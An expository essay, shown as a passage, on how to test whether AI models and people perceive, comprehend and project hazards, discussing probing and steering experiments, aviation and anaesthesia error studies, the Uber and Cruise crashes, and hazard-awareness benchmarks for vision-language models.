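Zhou then tried to find the part of each model that caused the false alarms. Attention heads are small units that move information between parts of the input. Ablating the eight heads in Qwen most closely linked to distance reduced the difference between near and far scores by about 11% but left the far scores as high as before. A probe also found a direction in Qwen's activations that separated false alarms from correct SAFE answers, with an AUROC of 0.80, but steering against it changed almost nothing. A successful probe can therefore reveal little about what a model uses.

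Ablating single neurons did no better. Another set of attention heads looked promising until Zhou found that removing them lowered the scores of near and far scenes alike, which has the same effect as raising the threshold.

Swapping the activations at the end of the prompt between near and far scenes had a large effect. In Qwen's later layers, it reversed which scene of a pair tended to get the higher score. Those activations therefore contained the distance information Qwen used, but they come just before the answer, so the result is only weak evidence of where the false alarms began.

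One correction worked, but only in Qwen. Whenever the probe indicated that the worker was far away, Zhou steered Qwen's activations away from HAZARD. Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms, so the steering has to be compared with that. When both methods caught about 78% of the near scenes, Qwen correctly cleared 58% of the far scenes with the steering (a specificity of 0.58) and 36% with a higher threshold. Applying the same steering regardless of the probe's output did about as well as a higher threshold.

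This shows that Qwen's activations contained enough information to avoid many of its false alarms. It doesn't show that Qwen could learn to use that information, because a probe that Zhou had trained with the right answers determined when to intervene. Using the probe's answer instead of Qwen's would have been more accurate.

### Does this hold outside the edited pictures?

The study covers two small models, one hazard and still images that Zhou constructed. The use of constructed images is the most important of these limitations. Zhou also tested Qwen on 140 unedited photographs of workers and excavators, half of which showed a worker inside the machine's operating radius. Qwen identified 65 of the 70 dangerous scenes as dangerous but only 8 of the 70 safe ones as safe. The probe for distance scored an AUROC of 0.52 on these photographs, which is about chance.

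Zhou regards the false alarms as the same decision failure. But the probe can't detect the distance, and the danger score barely separates the two groups (0.56), as we would expect from a relation failure. Qwen may still register distance in real photographs, but in a form this probe can't detect. The study provides good evidence of decision failure in the edited scenes but doesn't settle the question for real ones.

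Other evidence also suggests that models use less information than they take in. Zhou cites Fu and colleagues (2025), who found that vision-language models do much worse on visual tasks than simple readouts from their own visual encoders, the components that first process the image. They attributed this to the language part of the models, which failed to use visual information that was available throughout the network. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) found a similar gap in models that check AI agents' actions. The models' outputs did no better than chance at spotting one kind of unsafe tool use, but their activations could be used to identify the unsafe member of a pair up to 94% of the time.

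### Do probes find only what testers train them to find?

A sceptic can argue that the method itself produced these results. Zhou labelled scenes "near" and "far" and then fitted weights until the weighted sum separated them. With thousands of numbers to choose from, some combination was likely to work, even one unrelated to distance. In the far scenes, for instance, the worker usually had to stand well off to one side, so a probe could score well by measuring how close the worker was to the edge of the picture.

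Testing the probe on new scenes answers only part of this objection. Zhou's probe worked on pairs it hadn't been trained on, so it hadn't just memorised the examples. But all the pairs came from the same editing process, so a shortcut that works on some of them will probably work on the rest. The probe failed on real photographs, as we would expect if it had learned such a shortcut.

Jiao and Anderson ran a more convincing check. Their paired records of an agent's actions differed only in the description of the tool the agent had used. When they made the same kind of edit to the description of a tool the agent never called, which should not affect safety, their measure fell to about chance, so it was not just detecting edits to the text. Yet when they trained a linear probe to detect unsafe behaviour in general, its average score fell from 80.7 to 62.6 on sets of examples from sources outside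 its training data. The strongest ordinary safety model scored 61.1 on those sets, so the probe lost most of its advantage.

Researchers can also search a model's activations without using labels for what they hope to find. Zhou tried this with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features. One feature tracked workers fairly well (an AUROC of 0.86) and another tracked excavators (0.83), but the best one for distance reached only 0.55. Zhou concludes that Qwen spreads information about distance over many features. That is plausible, but so far only a probe that Zhou trained to find distance has detected this information.

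The objection is strongest when a tester wants to find dangers nobody has thought of, because a probe for balls will never reveal that a model has overlooked a cyclist. It is weaker when the tester has a particular danger in mind, since she can choose scenes that rule out the obvious shortcuts.

For the two cars that brake alike, the tester could train a probe on each car's activations to distinguish scenes where somebody may be about to step out from scenes where nobody is. She would train it only on scenes with balls, including balls rolling across empty car parks, so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting roundness. Then she would try it on scenes with scooters. If the probe worked for Car A but not for Car B, and if steering Car A's activations along the probe's direction made the car slow down on an empty street, she would have reason to expect Car A to slow for other objects she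 hadn't tried. She should still test the cars' behaviour by rolling a scooter out from behind the van.

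## Can failures of perceiving, comprehending and projecting be told apart?

Asking all three of Endsley's questions is not much better than asking one unless a tester can use the answers to sort failures by level. Researchers have tried to sort failures this way in written reports of mistakes, tests of AI models and records of crashed cars.

### Error counts from pilots and anaesthetists

In 1996, Jones and Endsley sorted the awareness errors in 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary US scheme. About 76% were errors of perception, 20% of comprehension and 3% of projection. People in aviation seem to rarely make errors once they have the facts.

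Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016), in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, did the same for hospitals. Two experts read 200 anonymous reports of errors and near misses in Germany. In each report they identified the critical action, such as giving the wrong drug, and decided whether poor awareness had led to it. They found an awareness error in 163 reports. The error was one of perception in 38% of the 200 reports, comprehension in 31.5% and projection in 12%.

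The aviation percentages are shares of the errors, while the hospital percentages are shares of all reports, including those with no awareness error. As shares of the 163 errors, the hospital figures become 47%, 39% and 15%. Comprehension and projection account for more than half of the hospital errors but less than a quarter of the aviation errors. Schulz and colleagues suggest that pilots always have the same instruments in front of them, whereas an anaesthetist has to decide what information to seek. They also point out that hospital staffing is less standardised.

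They may be right, but the counting method also affects the result. When several linked errors occurred, the experts recorded only the most basic one. For example, if nobody had attached an oxygen monitor and the doctor then failed to realise that the patient was short of oxygen, the experts recorded a perception error. This is a sensible way to look for the root of a problem, but it counts a projection error only when perception and comprehension were both sound. Projection errors will therefore look rare even among people who are bad at projection.

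"Perception error" is also a broad category. In one case, staff moved a patient without a monitor because fetching one took too long, and found on arrival that the patient's blood pressure was dangerously low. The experts classified this as a perception error, although the staff had no monitor to read and another monitor would have helped more than closer attention.

Some cases are hard to assign to a single level. In one, an anaesthetist connected a syringe that was supposed to contain remifentanil, a strong painkiller, but the nurse who prepared it had not yet added the drug. The ampoule was lying beside the syringe. The patient's heart rate and blood pressure rose. Schulz and colleagues classified this as a comprehension error because the anaesthetist had assumed that the syringe was ready. But they acknowledge that he may not have seen the ampoule, which would make it a perception error.

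In 90% of cases, the two experts initially agreed on whether there was an awareness error, but they agreed on its level in only 67%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.48 for the level, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They settled their differences by re-reading and discussion. Perception errors outnumbered comprehension errors by only 13 cases, a lead that looks fragile because the experts initially disagreed on the level in a third of the cases.

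Part of the problem is that the reports are short, their writers rarely describe what they were thinking, and the people who run the reporting system remove details that might identify someone. Schulz and colleagues also warn that only a minority of incidents are reported. The reports are good for finding particular things to fix, such as the small print on a syringe pump that hid a mix-up of two drugs, but they are a poor basis for saying at which level people fail most often.

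### Explanations from the driver

A person's own explanation helps less than one might expect to tell these failures apart. In *NARRATE*, Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recorded 35 experienced drivers in Brisbane explaining their decisions, either on the road or afterwards while watching the video. Annotators then marked where each explanation expressed perception, comprehension or projection. In one example, a driver perceives that a light is turning amber, understands that she needs to slow down, and anticipates that the car behind might not stop in time.

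Three annotators independently marked a sample of 303 explanations, using the same guidelines. One found projection in 13% of them, and the others found it in 60% and 72%. Kappa for all three annotators was 0.58 for perception, 0.20 for projection and 0.05 for comprehension. The comprehension figure is misleading, because all three agreed about comprehension on 79% of the sample. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which was high here because nearly every explanation contained some comprehension.

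The two annotators who often found projection agreed well with each other about where it was (0.69), so people can apply the distinction consistently if they interpret it the same way. The third annotator wasn't obviously wrong, however. A driver who says "I slowed down because the light was amber" has presumably predicted a red light but hasn't said so.

### Following the same hazards through all three levels

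A tester can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing the hazards in advance and asking about each one at every level, including the hazards the system handles well. Suppose two driving systems, Alder and Birch, each face 100 hazards and correctly project 45 of them. Their results at each step can differ even though their overall scores are the same, as they do in this example.

| | Alder | Birch |
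|---|---|---|
| Perceived, out of all hazards | 80 of 100 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Comprehended, out of those perceived | 60 of 80 (75%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| Projected, out of those comprehended | 45 of 60 (75%) | 45 of 48 (94%) |

Multiplying the three rates gives the overall score:

- Alder: 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.45
- Birch: 0.50 × 0.96 × 0.9375 = 0.45

Birch needs better perception. It misses 50 of the 100 hazards at the start, so even perfect comprehension and projection could not raise its total above 50. If it perceived 80 and its comprehension and projection rates stayed the same, it would project 72. Perfect perception would raise Alder's total only to about 56, so its engineers would do better to work on what it infers from what it perceives. With Birch's comprehension and projection rates, Alder would also reach 72.

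These forecasts assume that the later rates would stay the same, which may be too optimistic. The 50 hazards that Birch perceives may be the large, obvious ones, which are probably also the easiest to understand. The tester can check this by giving Birch an accurate written list of everything in each scene, with the ball as one item among twenty so that the list doesn't single it out, and asking what will happen next. If Birch now projects about 90 of the 100 hazards, its reasoning is as good as it seemed, but if it projects only 60, it has problems beyond perception. This check works only for systems that accept text.

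Alder's results also show why error counts can mislead. Under the German experts' rule, 20 of its 55 failures are in perception, 20 in comprehension and 15 in projection. The counts for perception and comprehension are equal even though Alder fails at perception 20% of the time and at comprehension 25% of the time. Alder has more chances to fail at perception because it has to perceive a hazard before it can comprehend it. A reporting system collects only failures, so the 76% from aviation can't show that pilots are worse at perceiving than at projecting.

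### A right projection after a wrong perception

The table leaves out some combinations of answers. Three questions, each answered correctly or incorrectly, give eight possible patterns for each hazard. If the levels formed a strict sequence and the questions measured them perfectly, only four patterns would occur: no correct answers, perception only, perception and comprehension, or all three. Real observers also produce other patterns. The Saudi triage nurses, for instance, did better on comprehension than on the patient's readings.

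Suppose Birch says that there is nothing in the lane but also that a child is about to run out, and it gives answers like these for 10 of the 50 hazards it failed to perceive. There are at least three explanations.

A system that predicts a child without perceiving the ball may be guessing. To check, the tester can show it paired scenes without the ball. If it also predicts a child in 20% of those scenes, we would expect about 10 correct guesses among 50 hazards, and guessing would be enough to explain that many. The same guessing would have inflated its score on the hazards it did perceive.

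Birch may have used a different cue, such as a woman on the pavement staring at the gap behind the van. In that case it perceived something useful, and the tester asked about the wrong cue.

Birch may also have registered the ball but answered the perception question incorrectly, as Qwen apparently did with some of the workers in the excavator study. To check, the tester removes only the ball and leaves the woman in place. If Birch no longer predicts a child, the ball was affecting its prediction, and the failure was in its answer to the perception question.

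It is better to report the ten answers separately and then change the scenes, because marking them all as successes would miss the guessing and marking them all as failures would miss the other two possibilities.

### Tests of AI models by level

*Towards Benchmarking Situational Awareness of Large Language Models* (Tang, Chu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SA-Bench, one of the first large tests of this kind, with 1,966 questions, all in text. The "evaluation" questions give technical data about ships and ask, for example, how well a ship could defend itself. The "forecast" questions give news articles and ask about coming events, such as where an attack will happen or which countries will cooperate.

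GPT-4o, the best model at the time, scored 71.9 on evaluation and 62.5 on forecasting, while people scored 88.7 and 82.1. Forecasting was harder for people too, so the model's lower score there doesn't show a special weakness in projection. The gap between two kinds of evaluation question was much wider. GPT-4o averaged about 88 on questions about what a single ship could do and about 39 on questions about ships working together. The models are long out of date, but the design is still instructive.

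Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation questions combine perception and comprehension, so the test can't measure perception alone. It also can't give rates like those for Alder and Birch, because the questions about different levels concern different situations. For example, a model's failure to predict an attack from a news article can't be traced to a misunderstanding of a ship in another question.

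*Foundation models on the bridge* comes closer, because its researchers marked three parts of the same answer about the same scene. They used ten harbour scenes of each of four types: a flag warning of divers below, a person in the water, a fire, and a sign such as "keep out". They added the fires and signs to real photographs with AI. Another AI model compared each answer with a description written by a person and gave marks from 0 to 1.

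The best five model settings scored 0.82–0.87 for naming the hazard, 0.81–0.85 for its implication and 0.84–0.88 for the proposed action, with no steady decline from one part to the next. In the worst quarter of answers, the averages were 0.16, 0.18 and 0.33. The researchers conclude that most failures begin with a missed or misread hazard. About 64% of answers about diver flags fell into this worst quarter, compared with 1% of those about fires.

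The conclusion is plausible, since the flags were small, unlike the fires. But naming the hazard made up half of the total mark used to select the worst quarter, so answers with low hazard marks were bound to be common there. The hazard mark also combines perception and comprehension. A model that calls the diver flag a buoy may have failed to make out the flag, or may have made it out but failed to interpret it correctly. Asking about the object's colour and shape would help to separate these failures. The third mark is for an action, so the study has no separate measure of projection.

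Choosing a precise action was harder for the models than describing one. When they had to pick one of several numbered paths, the best model chose a path that people found acceptable in 68% of scenes. Always holding position would have been acceptable in 45%.

*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 500 photographs of roads in Bangladesh. The models had to determine whether there was a major hazard, identify its type, and classify the risk as immediate, latent, both or neither. A latent hazard is one that may become a threat later, such as a pedestrian half hidden by a bus.

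| Question | Three models' accuracy | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a major hazard? | 88.0–89.2% | 89.0% ("yes") |
| What kind is it? | 27.6–38.2% | 41.0% (rickshaw or similar vehicle) |
| Is the risk immediate or latent? | 1.6–12.4% | 80.8% ("latent") |

The models scored well on the first question, which tested whether they detected a hazard, and poorly on the later ones. The first score is not evidence of perception, because a program that said "yes" to every photograph would have done as well. On the second question, all three models did worse than a program that always answered "rickshaw". Qwen gave that answer for 426 of the 500 photographs.

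The timing scores are too low for ignorance to explain, because picking one of the four answers at random would get about 25% right. The weakest model, MiniCPM, called every risk either "immediate" or "both", and "both" was never the correct answer. It may be unable to tell a present danger from a future one. Or it may predict that the half-hidden pedestrian will step out, and label that an immediate risk. Its answers depend on how it uses the word "immediate" as well as on its projection.

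Al Maruf and colleagues point out that a single photograph also doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Four students each labelled a quarter of the photographs, and two of them then reviewed the whole set. Nobody measured how often independent labellers would have agreed, which matters given what happened with the Brisbane drivers' explanations. The results are good evidence that these models answer the questions badly, but they give little indication of whether the models fail at perceiving, comprehending or projecting.

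Failures also cluster at different levels in different tests. In the harbour test, models mostly seem to have failed to recognise the hazard, while results from the edited excavator scenes pointed to a failure at the later step of deciding. Some of this variation is probably real, because a small flag is harder to see than a worker beside a digger. The rest comes from the questions, none of which isolates a single level well.

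### The Uber crash in Tempe

The records of crashed automated cars are more detailed. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* records that Herzberg, 49, was walking a bicycle at 9:58 p.m. According to the NTSB's summary page, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the road was dry and had street lighting, and an operator was sitting in the driver's seat while the software drove.

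The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as Smart Cities Dive reports from the NTSB's findings. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 100 metres in that time. But the software kept changing its classification of her. Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) quotes the NTSB's conclusion that the system therefore "was unable to correctly predict the path of the detected object".

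*Blind Spot* explains the mechanism. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it reset its tracking of her, so it failed to recognise that she was moving into the car's path. The last seconds went as follows:

- At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane. The software treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her.
- Moments later, it classified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course, and abandoned the plan.
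- At 1.2 seconds, the car was travelling at 40 miles an hour. Uber had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, so the car slowed only gradually.
- About a second after that, the software alerted the operator, who grabbed the wheel.

It is hard to say which level failed. The sensors detected Herzberg early, so in the everyday sense the car perceived her. But in Endsley's model, perception includes how things are moving, and her list of perception errors includes memory loss, which is a fair description of resetting the track. According to Smart Cities Dive, another cause was that the system did not treat Herzberg as likely to cross because she was not at a crosswalk. That could count as an error of comprehension or projection. The final result, a wrong prediction of her path, is plainly an error of projection.

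The German experts' rule would count all this as a single perception error. An engineer who saw only that label might fit a better sensor, but this would not have helped much because the existing sensors had detected Herzberg when she was about 100 metres away. The useful repairs were to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to allow for people who cross outside crosswalks. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). This is the company's own estimate, but it suggests that the information needed to avoid her was available in time.

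The disabled brakes were a separate problem, which no question about awareness would have revealed. At 1.2 seconds the car was about 21 metres from her. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from that moment, it would have hit her at roughly 10 miles an hour.

The operator's failure is much easier to classify, because Fortune reports that she was watching a video on a phone and didn't see Herzberg in time.

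### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car.

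Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes what happened next. The taxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her. She then dropped out of view of the lidar, the laser sensor it used to detect objects. The taxi's left wheel ran over her, and the taxi stopped. But the software wrongly classified the frontal impact as a side collision, so the taxi moved off to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She was seriously injured but survived.

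Exponent identified errors about where the woman was, which part of the taxi had hit her, and where the taxi itself was. The last error came from a mapping mistake, and meant the taxi did not register that it was already in the outermost lane. CarExpert's *GM's driverless car division admits failings after pedestrian collision* reports that this error was not a leading cause. Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the defect was that the Collision Detection Subsystem might make the car pull over after some collisions when it should stay still.

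A tester would have to decide which hazard to ask about. Before the impact, the hazard was that the woman might end up in front of the taxi. Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted this, so marking it down for projection would be unfair. After the impact, the hazard was that the taxi might move with a person underneath it. The taxi had perceived her well a moment earlier but handled this second hazard disastrously, and a single score for whether it "noticed the pedestrian" would hide that change.

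The error about the second hazard again fits more than one level. The taxi registered the blow on the wrong part of the car, which is a misperception. But it had tracked a woman until she was directly in front of it, then registered a collision and stopped detecting her. A person would infer from her disappearance that she was probably under the car. On this view, the error was a failure of comprehension, because the taxi did not combine information it already had.

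Engineers could fix the problem without deciding which kind of failure it was. They could improve the collision sensor, make the software keep a record of a pedestrian who disappears from view at close range, or make the car stay still after any unexplained collision.

### Where the levels fall in an end-to-end system

Investigators could trace both crashes in this detail because the software recorded intermediate results, such as an object's label and predicted path. An end-to-end system may not produce such results, because engineers train a single neural network to turn camera images directly into steering and speed, without requiring it to output labels such as "ball" or "child".

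In such a network, perception may not be confined to the early layers, or projection to the late ones. Linear probes might first detect both the ball and the chance of someone stepping out at the same layer. The boundary between perception and projection isn't sharp even in principle. To register that the ball is rolling towards the right, a network has to compare several frames, and it then needs little more to predict where the ball will be next.

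If the system also produces language, the tester could ask it to explain its driving. Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues want automated cars to give explanations like those of experienced drivers, and 59% of the explanations they collected contain all three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. A model trained on these explanations would learn to mention a cue, what it means and what might follow, and could do so even if the part of the network that sets the speed had used only the cue.

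The tester can instead define the levels by the changes she makes to the scene. She starts with the ball rolling out from behind the van, and measures how much the car slows. Then she makes one change at a time:

- To test perception, she makes the ball harder to see, for example by using a grey one at dusk. If the car no longer slows, it probably failed to pick out the ball.
- To test comprehension, she keeps the ball just as visible but changes what it implies. It might fall from the back of an open van that is visibly empty of people, on a street with nobody else about. A car that slows just as much may be responding to the ball alone.
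- To test projection, she puts a high fence between the pavement and the road, with a gap at the bottom just large enough for the ball. Someone was probably still playing behind the fence, but a child can't run out. If the car slows as much as it did without the fence, it may not be using the child's likely path.

None of these results is conclusive on its own, since a very cautious car might slow in every case. But the tester can make the comparisons without finding a boundary inside the network, and each one points to a different kind of scene to add to the training data.

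## Does being asked about danger change what is noticed?

Asking an observer "Is there a hazard here?" may cause the noticing that the question is meant to measure. A learner taking the British hazard test knows that every clip contains a hazard, but a driver on the road gets no such warning and may be looking for a house number when a ball rolls out from behind a van. To test for unprompted noticing, a tester has to check whether the observer mentions or acts on a danger when the task did not ask about danger.

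### People absorbed in another task

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "inattentional blindness" for missing something unexpected in plain view because one is attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video and count the passes between players in white shirts. About half miss a person in a gorilla suit who walks through the game.

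For a miss to count as inattentional blindness, the object must be completely unexpected, and people must be able to do their task without detecting it. Each person can therefore take the test only once, because anyone who has just been told about an unexpected object will look for another. Some researchers add a final trial in which people have no task except to look, to confirm that they can see the object.

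In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT scans for lung nodules, which are small growths. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, those 20 spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained the gorilla, and 12 of them looked straight at it.

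A gorilla in a lung scan has no clinical importance, so a radiologist loses little by ignoring it. A later study by Lauren Williams, Drew and others instead used a breast tumour 9 centimetres across and swollen lymph nodes. Physician's Weekly reports that 66% of radiologists searching for lung nodules missed the tumour and 30% missed the lymph nodes. In a follow-up, 30 radiologists searched for a broader range of abnormalities, and 3% missed the tumour and 10% missed the lymph nodes. Hults and colleagues add that the second group had a list of things they might find.

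Radiologists who had that list almost never missed a large breast tumour, but those who were looking for nodules missed it far more often. An examiner who gave every radiologist the list would therefore badly underestimate how often tumours are missed during a search for nodules. Experience made no difference to who missed the tumour.

### A question before, or a question after

In *Failure to perceive clinical events*, Greig, Higham and Nobre asked their questions after the event instead. They showed 142 volunteers a video of a simulated cardiac arrest in which the patient's oxygen supply came loose. About three in four failed to notice the disconnection. The volunteers ranged from medical students to resuscitation instructors, and even in the most experienced group, about 70% missed it.

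*Perceptual Error in Medical Practice* (Greig, 2016) describes the video, which lasted 50 seconds. The oxygen was disconnected for about the last ten, which changed both the picture and the sound. Greig first invited comments on the team's performance and asked whether people had noticed anything unusual. Only 11 of the 142 mentioned the oxygen. He then gave them a list of possible events to tick, and 34 ticked the oxygen malfunction. The "three in four" figure for those who missed it comes from this list. Based on what people volunteered before seeing the list, more than nine in ten missed it.

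Some of the 23 extra people may have been guessing. The list included events that never happened, and 31 people ticked at least one of them. Eight ticked a defibrillator malfunction, although the defibrillator had worked properly. If about eight people also ticked the oxygen malfunction by guessing, the other 15 or so had probably noticed the problem but not thought it worth mentioning, or remembered it only when they read the list.

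Greig's list could change only what people reported, because they saw it after the video had ended. The radiologists had their list before they looked at the scans, so it could also change what they looked for. This difference mostly disappears with a vision-language model, because the model usually still has the picture when it is asked the question and can search it again.

Hults and colleagues doubt that the cardiac-arrest study is a clean test of inattentional blindness. The video contained other surprises, such as a change in the colour of the team's hats, and a viewer who spotted one might have started looking for more. That would have made people more likely to notice the oxygen, so it doesn't explain why so many missed it. Of the 100 people who answered a final question about inattentional blindness, 77 had already heard of it or the gorilla video, and they noticed no more than the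 others.

### Told to hunt for hazards

Some hospitals train staff by planting hazards in a mock patient room and asking them to find and write down as many as they can (*Patient safety in the 'Room of Horrors' simulation*, 2025). The 23 errors in *Room of errors simulation for improving patient safety knowledge* (2026) included a needle in the bed, unlocked bed wheels and a missing sign to warn that the patient was likely to fall.

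Everyone who enters a room of hazards knows that something is wrong with it, but people still miss things. *Room of hazards* (Wang, Banda and Rodwin, 2022) compared doctors, nurses and other hospital workers, and nurses found the most hazards. All the groups had trouble with hazards of omission, where the danger is that something is missing, and with hazards that took two steps of reasoning. Being told to look for danger helps little with a missing sign, because people can't notice that it is missing unless they already know it should be there.

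In *Feasibility and acceptability of hazard prediction training for potential hazard prevention*, staff at a hospital in Laos searched photographs of their workplace for hazards. They found 11 of the 20 hazards that the nursing department had listed, and five that it had not thought of. A tester who marked strictly against the list would have given them no credit for those five.

Drivers can also miss hazards while looking for them. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which people saw road scenes for 1.5 seconds each and judged whether they were safe to drive in. One in ten did not report a child running towards the road, and more than half did not report a person standing close beside the road. So asking people directly about danger makes them much more likely to notice it, but doesn't guarantee that they will. An observer who misses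 a hazard even when asked would probably miss it on the job, where even observers who find it when asked might miss it.

### The Proactive Safety Bench

*Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Proactive Safety Bench, which tests whether an AI system can warn people about everyday dangers without being asked. It has 416 scenarios, of which 128 are shown in one to four AI-generated images and 288 are written logs of part of somebody's day. The dangers come from safety books and government websites, and include eating wild mushrooms and leaving a heater on in an empty house. Every scenario stops before any harm is done.

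The researchers ran each of 36 models 16 times per scenario and used another model to judge whether the warnings named the right danger. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best, was right in 71% of its runs on pictures and 64% on logs. But it missed 45% of the picture dangers and 55% of the log dangers at least once in 16 attempts.

Gemini's misses were concentrated in some of the pictures. If every picture were equally hard, a model that was right 71% of the time would get a given picture right 16 times in a row less than 1% of the time. Gemini got 55% of them right all 16 times, so it must have caught the remaining dangers in only about a third of its runs on average. A tester who ran each picture once couldn't have told a danger that Gemini always caught from one that it caught by luck.

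The test is less "proactive" than its name suggests. No user asked a question, but the instructions told each model that it was a "Reminder Agent" whose job was to identify safety hazards, and that it should answer "None" if it found none. Like staff in a Room of Horrors, the models were told to look for dangers but not which ones to expect.

### Unstable reasoning or missing knowledge?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models fail because their reasoning is unstable, not because they lack knowledge about safety. They give three main pieces of evidence.

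First, they turned the safety rules behind the pictures into statements and asked models whether each was true. All the models tested this way scored above 80%. The test was fairly easy because "true" was always the correct answer, though a model also had to give a sound explanation.

Second, they went back to cases that two models had failed, gave the models the relevant safety rule, and asked whether anyone in the scene was breaking it. The models now found the problem in 68–93% of cases. On the logs, Gemini 2.5 Pro found it in 1,217 of the 1,646 cases it had failed, so it could evidently understand most of these logs well enough to find the danger once it knew what to look for.

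Third, repetition helped even weak models. GPT-4.1 nano was right in only about 30% of its runs on the pictures, but it caught 87.5% of the dangers at least once in 32 attempts and 91.4% in 128. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that guesses differently on each attempt will eventually name most common household dangers. The benchmark also has no safe scenes to show how often the model reports dangers that aren't there.

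The models probably knew the rules, but the evidence doesn't show that reasoning is the problem, because a model may know a rule and fail to recall it when it matters. Yuan and colleagues suggest failed recall as an explanation, having found that models built for extended reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1, did worse than some ordinary ones. Their second experiment can't separate failed recall from failed reasoning, because the question supplied the rule. A tester could instead give the model ten rules, only one of which applies. If the model then finds the danger, it had probably failed to recall the rule before, but if it still misses the danger, it has trouble applying the rule to the scene.

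These models are now old. In June 2026, a group including some of the same researchers published a video version, *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 newer models on 740 clips, 259 of them safe. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave some warning before the accident in 93.6% of the dangerous clips, but its first warning came at the right time and named the right danger in only 20.0%. Models that caught more dangers generally also raised more false alarms. Because the models had to decide whether to issue a warning for every 0.3 seconds of video, they could not be occupied with another task, so this version doesn't test unprompted noticing either.

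### The same clip with and without the word "danger"

A more direct test keeps the scene the same and changes only the question. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Sports to Safety*, using 2,440 videos of sports accidents and 448 safe ones. They cut each accident video at the first visible sign of trouble, such as an unsteady take-off, and each safe video at its most vigorous moment. Then they either asked whether there was any danger, present or imminent, or asked for a description of the situation and the most important things to pay attention to.

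| Share of clips in which the model warned of danger | Accident clips | Safe clips |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8, asked about danger | 88% | 88% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8, asked for a description | 59% | 13% |
| GPT-5, asked about danger | 67% | 59% |
| GPT-5, asked for a description | 64% | 28% |

When asked directly about danger, Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, gave just as many warnings on safe clips as on accident clips, so its answers did not indicate whether an accident was coming. On the accident clips alone, the direct question seemed to make it much better at noticing danger. Its descriptions of the clips were far more informative than its direct answers. This was also true of GPT-5, although its warnings on accident clips hardly depended on the question.

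Asking about danger did help Doubao notice some real hazards. It gave the correct cause of the coming accident in 40% of the accident clips when asked about danger, and in 27% when asked for a description. Part of this increase may be due to the wording, since only the question about danger asked for the source of the hazard. The request for a description also contained a fairly broad hint, "most critical elements or events", and without it Doubao might have given even fewer warnings.

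Qiu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on their annotated videos. When asked to describe the accident clips, it warned of danger in 9% of them before training and 84% afterwards. Its false alarms on the safe clips rose much less, from 9% to 20%. A model's failure to mention danger may therefore depend a good deal on its training, and developers may be able to change it.

### Counting ribs

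*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) is the closest thing to the gorilla experiment for AI models. Shin added a star or a faint disc to the lung in 12 chest images, most of them X-rays. In some runs, Shin asked the model to count the pairs of ribs, and in others to describe everything, "including anything unexpected or artificial". GPT-4o never mentioned the star when counting ribs, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the star in 54% of the rib-counting runs.

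Shin also wrote 64 radiology cases as text. Each described a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. When asked to report all important findings, four models mentioned the second finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. When asked to report only the nodule, none of the four ever mentioned the second finding.

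One objection is that the models were only following instructions. Shin replies that the people who missed the gorilla were also following an instruction, to count passes. But a person who missed the gorilla will usually say so when asked afterwards, while a model that leaves a collapsed lung out of a report about a nodule may have registered it and judged it off topic. The lengths of the answers suggest that this happened at least some of the time. In another experiment, models asked a single narrow question about the nodule gave answers averaging 189 characters and almost never mentioned the second finding. When they were asked more questions about the nodule, their answers grew longer, and the Claude models began to mention the second finding again.

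A patient with a collapsed lung is in the same danger whether the model failed to detect it or detected it but didn't mention it, but the two failures need different fixes.

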